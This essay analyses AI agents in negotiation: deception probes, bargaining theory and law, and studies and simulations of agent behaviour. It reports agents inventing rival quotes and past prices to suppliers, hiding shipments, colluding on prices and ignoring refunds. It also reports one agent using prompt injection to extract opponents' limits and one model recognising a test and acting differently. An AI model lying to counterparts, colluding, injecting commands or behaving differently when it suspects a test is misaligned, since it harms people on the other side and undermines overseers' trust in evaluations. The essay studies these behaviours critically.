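A probe with a high AUC can also miss many falsehoods when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for false statements with an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsehoods when set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral messages, but only 18.9% when set to give them on 1%. The researchers obtained the activations by replaying Gemini's transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, so the probe could detect signs of deception in the text but not what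 Gemini itself was computing.

False alarms matter most when lies are rare. Suppose one message in 100 is a lie, and a probe catches 57% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest messages. In 10,000 messages, it would catch 57 of the 100 lies and flag 198 honest messages, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. The probe could still help choose which transcripts a person should read, but its warnings would not justify accusing an agent of lying.

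Probes also require access to the model's activations. Developers have this access, and so does anyone running an open model on their own computers, but a customer negotiating with a company's agent normally doesn't. Better probes would help that customer only if the company used them and acted on the results.

### Which premises hold, and for which agents

It is well established that the strongest current models can mislead others, especially in games with conversation. This is much less clear for older and smaller models such as Llama 3.2. Many models also mislead others without being asked to when it benefits them, but the range in *Four Bridges*, from 6% to 100%, is too wide to treat this as a general property of language-model agents. This tendency has to be measured for each model, in more than one setting.

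Some agents also deceive people who haven't agreed to it, at least in simulations. All six models in the bidding experiment made false claims to a client, and knowing whether they bluff at poker would add very little to that evidence. Pluribus bluffs well but can't deceive anyone outside poker, because it can do nothing except play the game. If a language-model agent is known only to bluff at cards, it is unproven that it would deceive people elsewhere. There is more reason for concern about a model trained to win customers or votes, because that kind of training has directly increased false claims.

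A person who deals with an agent only once and cannot check what it says usually cannot tell whether it is deceiving them. A developer may be able to catch outright lies with probes, even when the text shows no sign of them. Neither can reliably detect an agent that misleads by staying silent or by choosing which truths to tell.

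## Agents that bargain and compete with people

Bargaining over a used bicycle resembles playing poker. The seller knows the lowest price they would accept, the buyer knows the highest they would pay, and each studies the other's offers for clues. Either can walk away, as a poker player can fold. Some moves are believable because they risk a loss, as bets do. A buyer who leaves the shop risks losing the bicycle, so leaving is better evidence of a low limit than saying "That's too much." Economists call such a move a costly signal.

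Poker players divide a fixed number of chips, but a sale normally leaves both sides better off, so a bluff that scares the other side away also hurts the bluffer. Unlike a bet, which promises nothing, an offer usually becomes a contract if the other side accepts it. Reputations also outlast the deal, and an agent's reputation can spread further than a person's because copies of one model may bargain for thousands of people. Finally, the other side may not know to expect bluffing. A professional buyer expects some, but a person selling a late parent's car may take every statement as sincere.

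### A sale between limits of $80 and $100

Suppose the seller would accept anything above $80 and the buyer would pay anything below $100. Any price in between leaves both better off, and together they gain $20. The table shows how three tactics might divide that gain, and what happens if an agent reveals its limit or the talks fail.

| What happens | Price | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
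| Both keep their limits to themselves | $90 | $10 | $10 |
| The buyer feigns low interest | $85 | $5 | $15 |
| The seller invents a rival offer of $95 | $96 | $16 | $4 |
| The buyer's agent reveals its limit | $99 | $19 | $1 |
| Someone walks away | – | $0 | $0 |

A seller can withhold their limit by declining to name it, which leaves the buyer ignorant but gives them no new false belief. A buyer who feigns low interest wants the seller to think the buyer's limit is nearer $90. Shrugging misleads without asserting anything, while saying "I don't really need a bicycle" is a lie if the buyer badly wants one. Either way, the buyer misrepresents their own wishes, and most sellers know to doubt such signals.

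A seller who invents a rival offer makes a false claim about the outside world. A real offer of $95 would raise the seller's minimum price to $95, because the seller could take it. An invented offer falsely suggests the same minimum, and the buyer usually can't check whether the offer exists.

The break-even calculation for this lie is the same as for a poker bluff. If the seller could have gotten $90 by bargaining honestly, the lie risks a gain of $10 to win another $6, so it raises the seller's expected gain only if it works more than 10/16, or 62.5%, of the time. When a poker bluff fails, the caller wins the pot, but a failed lie in bargaining can leave both sides without a sale they wanted. If the buyer's limit had been $94, for example, the claim of a $95 offer would have ended the talks.

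Even concealment without any false statement can prevent a deal. In 1983, the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a sale in which each side writes down one price. If the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. Suppose each side thinks the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $140. In the equilibrium they describe, a seller with limit *s* and a buyer with limit *b* write down

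seller: (2/3)*s* + 38.33, buyer: (2/3)*b* + 21.67.

The seller would accept as little as $80 and the buyer would pay up to $100, so a trade would gain them $20 in total. But the seller asks $91.67 and the buyer offers $88.33, so they don't trade, even though each has shaded their price by a sensible amount.

A negotiator who hides everything can also miss ways to increase the combined gain. If the seller can deliver the bicycle for $3 and the buyer would pay $12 for delivery, including it adds $9 to the $20 gain. They will find this out only if one of them mentions delivery. A good agent therefore keeps its user's limit private but says what else the user cares about.

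### What custom and law allow

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which most US states have adopted in some form, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. According to the official comment, estimates of price or value in a negotiation, and statements about what settlement a party would accept, "ordinarily are not taken as statements of material fact". On the usual reading, a lawyer selling the bicycle could say "My client won't go below $90", but could not invent a rival offer of $95.

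The rule binds only lawyers, but it is a useful guide to what experienced negotiators expect. It classifies statements by subject rather than by honesty, since the lawyer knows that the statement about $90 is false.

The law of misrepresentation applies to everyone. In most of the United States, a person can cancel a contract if a false statement of fact led them to agree to it, the statement was fraudulent or material, and they had good reason to rely on it. To win damages for fraud, they generally must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, meant them to rely on it, and caused them a loss. Courts have applied these rules to invented competing offers. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corporation* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had allegedly faked a higher offer from another tenant.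 Negotiators can normally stay silent about their own limits, although sellers must disclose some facts, such as certain hidden defects in a house.

An agent can't pay damages, so the person or company that uses it is generally responsible for what it tells others. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but US law likewise tends to treat software as a tool of whoever uses it.

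Fraud is harder to apply because an agent may invent a rival offer without anyone at the company knowing. A buyer who can't prove fraud might still be able to cancel the sale, since a material false statement can be enough without intent to deceive. The law is less settled on when the model's developer should share the cost.

### Bluffing in auctions and trading games

In the study *Do Language Models Deceive?*, several leading models competed in art auctions. They behaved deceptively in 44% of competitive interactions without being told to, and their private reasoning differed from what they said in public. They gave their own tactics names such as "false disinterest" and "strategic misdirection".

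The 44% figure combines feigned disinterest, which is common and mostly accepted at auctions, with tactics that may be worse, so it is not a rate of the kind of lying that would concern a court. It does show that models use haggling tactics without being asked. Judging whether people should worry would require knowing how many of the deceptive statements were about facts, such as a painting's history or another bidder's plans.

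Card games can isolate the part of bargaining that resembles poker. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) adapts a German game in which four players collect sets of animal cards. A player can challenge an opponent who holds the same kind of animal. The challenger offers money cards face down, and some of these can be worth nothing. The opponent either takes the money unseen and gives up animals, or makes a hidden counter-offer. If there is a counter-offer, the two players swap their money and the higher offer wins the animals. An offer of only worthless cards succeeds if the opponent accepts it, but loses to any counter-offer above zero.

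Seven inexpensive language models and three simple programs played 242 games in all. The table shows six of the ten players over 98 comparable games, with the strongest first.

| Player | Offers worth nothing | Hidden offers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 36.3% |
| TrackerAgent (program) | 27.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 7.0% | 32.1% |
| SetRaceAgent (program) | 23.0% | 34.8% |
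| EconomyAgent (program) | 30.6% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 25.7% | 51.1% |

A shorter workshop version of *Cattle Trade*, with six models and 33 games, concluded that pure bluffing strategies do badly. In the larger results, the two best language models bluffed least and the worst bluffed most, but TrackerAgent came second while bluffing three times as often as Gemini 3 Flash. TrackerAgent tracked how much money each opponent probably had and adjusted its offers accordingly.

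Choosing the right opponent seems to have mattered more than how often a player bluffed. Gemini 3 Flash made worthless offers to opponents who had no money left to counter with, and offered 500 or more to rich ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite once challenged for a goose when it had no money cards, and lost to a counter-offer of ten.

Players could not talk in this game, so an empty offer is a bluff that involves no false statement, like a bluffing bet in poker. Müller and Müller tested only cheap models at a low reasoning setting, and no people took part.

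### Trials with people and real goods

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest negotiation contest between agents, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They invited 253 participants from more than 50 countries to write the agents' prompts. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a used chair, a tenancy and a job offer.

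The researchers had another model rate how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often, which earned them more overall when there were several issues to trade. But they got less from the deals they made, while dominant agents got more. This fits the bicycle example, in which driving the other side away loses the whole $20.

The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages so that the other agent would obey them. It made opponents reveal their bargaining positions, then objected to any terms worse than those they had revealed. A buyer who learns this way that the seller would accept $80 can offer $81. This is closer to looking at an opponent's cards than to bluffing. Opponents' ratings of the experience put the agent in the bottom 4% on that measure.

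The agent with the best combined results planned thoroughly in private and took precautions against such attacks. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for how its opponents felt afterwards. So an agent can protect its secrets and bargain hard without antagonising the other side.

Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people take part in 1,550 negotiations with the agents, but reported the results before they had finished collecting data. People's ratings of the experience were moderately correlated with agents' ratings (0.54), which is some evidence that warmth works on people too. The researchers measured deals and feelings but did not measure false claims.

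In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bargained for people rather than against them. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. In the version whose deals were carried out, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

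In two of the four parallel versions, each person was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, each about a fifth of the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed versions, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of users who gave that instruction.

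Anthropic gives no rate of false claims, but describes one example. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, an agent said it had been busy "moving into my new place". The company suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. The remark gained the agent nothing, so it was probably not a bargaining tactic, though a stranger could have believed it. The market was friendly, since the traders were colleagues who would meet in person.

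Agents have also run real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's partner in that trial, the testing company Andon Labs, later put agents in charge of seven vending machines at various offices, according to its *Safety Report August 2025*. People often outwit the agents in such shops. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded one agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock.

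### Invented quotes in a simulated business

The most detailed reports of agents lying for commercial advantage come from a simulation, Vending-Bench 2. A model gets $500 and a vending machine, and spends a simulated year negotiating with suppliers, setting prices and dealing with customers. Its score is the money it has at the end. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

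Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The rule is strict because models often misremember prices.

By that rule, all three models in the title lied to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda and asked its supplier for $1.00, but the supplier refused. The model then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. Both lies are versions of the invented rival offer, but told by a buyer instead of a seller.

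The table compares average results when each model ran a machine on its own. The conduct comes from both versions of the simulation.

| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct towards suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Invented a quote and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Misquoted a rival's price and hid duplicate shipments |
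| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented past prices |

The honest model earned the most, so success did not require lying. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 largely gave up the deceptive tactics of earlier Claude models and also earned less. The models differ in too many other ways for either comparison to isolate the effect of lying. In the bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues, giving agents permission to deceive led them to make more false claims but did not win them more contracts.

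Closely related models also behaved differently. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered and rejected them about 30 times. A company that switches to a new version can't assume it will bargain like the old one.

Price-fixing harms customers who never see what the sellers say to one another. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), agents playing sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk to one another, and colluded sooner when the researchers pressed them to make a profit. An agent could be completely honest with the other sellers and still do customers serious harm.

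No real supplier lost money in these simulations, and the models may have known it. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a later test, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and recalled details from a paper about it. The model suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake, and it placed only small orders and haggled weakly. Such suspicions could make a model lie more freely or behave better than usual. The simulation is good evidence that models can invent these lies and use them effectively, but it is not a reliable measure of how often they would lie to people.

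### Whose trust is at stake

Whether an agent is trustworthy depends on who relies on it. The counterpart, the person on the other side of the deal, needs its factual claims to be true and its promises to hold. The user it bargains for needs it to try hard, keep secrets and report honestly on what it did. The operator, the company that deploys it, needs it to stay within the law and the company's own limits. In a small business, the user and the operator may be the same person.

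An agent that never conceals anything would serve its user badly. If it tells a seller that its user would pay $100, the user will probably pay nearly that much. Withholding the limit wrongs nobody, because the seller has no right to know it. An agent that invents a rival offer may save its user a few dollars, but it takes that money from the seller by deception and exposes the user or operator to a legal claim.

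So the counterpart has no reason to reject an agent for being willing to bluff while hiding its limit, any more than it would with a human negotiator. The counterpart should worry about the agent stating false facts. The user's concern is that the agent may bargain less well without anyone noticing, which is what caused the losses in Project Deal, rather than any reported lie.

An agent that seems to serve its operator well can also harm it. In six Arena runs, Claude Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one run, Opus reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty. A real shop that did this would probably get complaints and lose customers later, which the final balance may not capture.

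Lies about rival offers also hurt honest users. If buyers learn that a popular model invents such offers, they may not believe a seller who uses it and really has an offer of $95. The same model negotiates for honest and dishonest sellers, so buyers have little reason to treat them differently.

### Remedies and what they cost

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. The agent could say at the start that it is a machine, name its client, and explain that it will try to get that client a good price. This would help people who might otherwise mistake a seller's agent for a neutral adviser. But knowing that an agent is partisan doesn't reveal which of its claims are false. Disclosing that it is a machine also invites attacks that work only on machines, such as the prompt injection in the negotiation contest.

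The operator would protect the counterpart more directly by forbidding the agent to make false claims about rival offers, costs, past prices, stock and deadlines, while allowing it to refuse to state its limit. This rule would be close to Model Rule 4.1, but the operator could also forbid false statements about the limit. The user would lose some bargaining power against people who lie, though GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the loss need not be large.

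Instructing an agent not to lie may not be enough. Anthropic's rules tell Claude not to lie to the people it deals with, but Claude models still invented quotes. An agent that can't state falsehoods may also turn to misleading truths, which are harder to list in advance. For example, "Other people have looked at this bicycle" may be true even if none of them wanted it.

Logs make a ban easier to enforce. Whenever an agent cites another supplier's price, software could search the agent's records for a matching message and block the claim if it finds none. That check would have stopped Opus 5.5 from passing off a refused request as its current price, but it would also block true claims based on an unrecorded phone call. The counterpart can't be allowed to read the full logs during the talks because they contain the user's limit. An independent auditor could read them instead, but that costs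 money and exposes the user's private business to the auditor.

Binding commitments make an agent's words more believable because there are consequences for breaking them. A seller who claims a rival offer could attach a signed copy, and an operator could promise to honour any price its agent agrees to. But the rival may want its quote kept private, and a company that had to honour every promise would lose a lot of money if customers talked its agent into giving away the stock. Operators can limit this risk by capping what the agent may agree to, or by having a person approve larger deals, as TechRepublic recommends. Approval takes time, and a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary may not notice a lie in the conversation. A complaints channel also has to lead to action. In the Arena, every report to management received the same automated reply and nothing happened.

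A marketplace can sometimes remove the reason to bluff by setting the price itself. It could price the bicycle at $90 and ask each side only to accept or refuse. Neither side gains by misstating its limit, because its answer can't change the price. However, this method prevents some good deals. If the seller's limit were $92 and the buyer's $110, the seller would refuse, and the two would lose a combined gain of $18 that they might have found by haggling.
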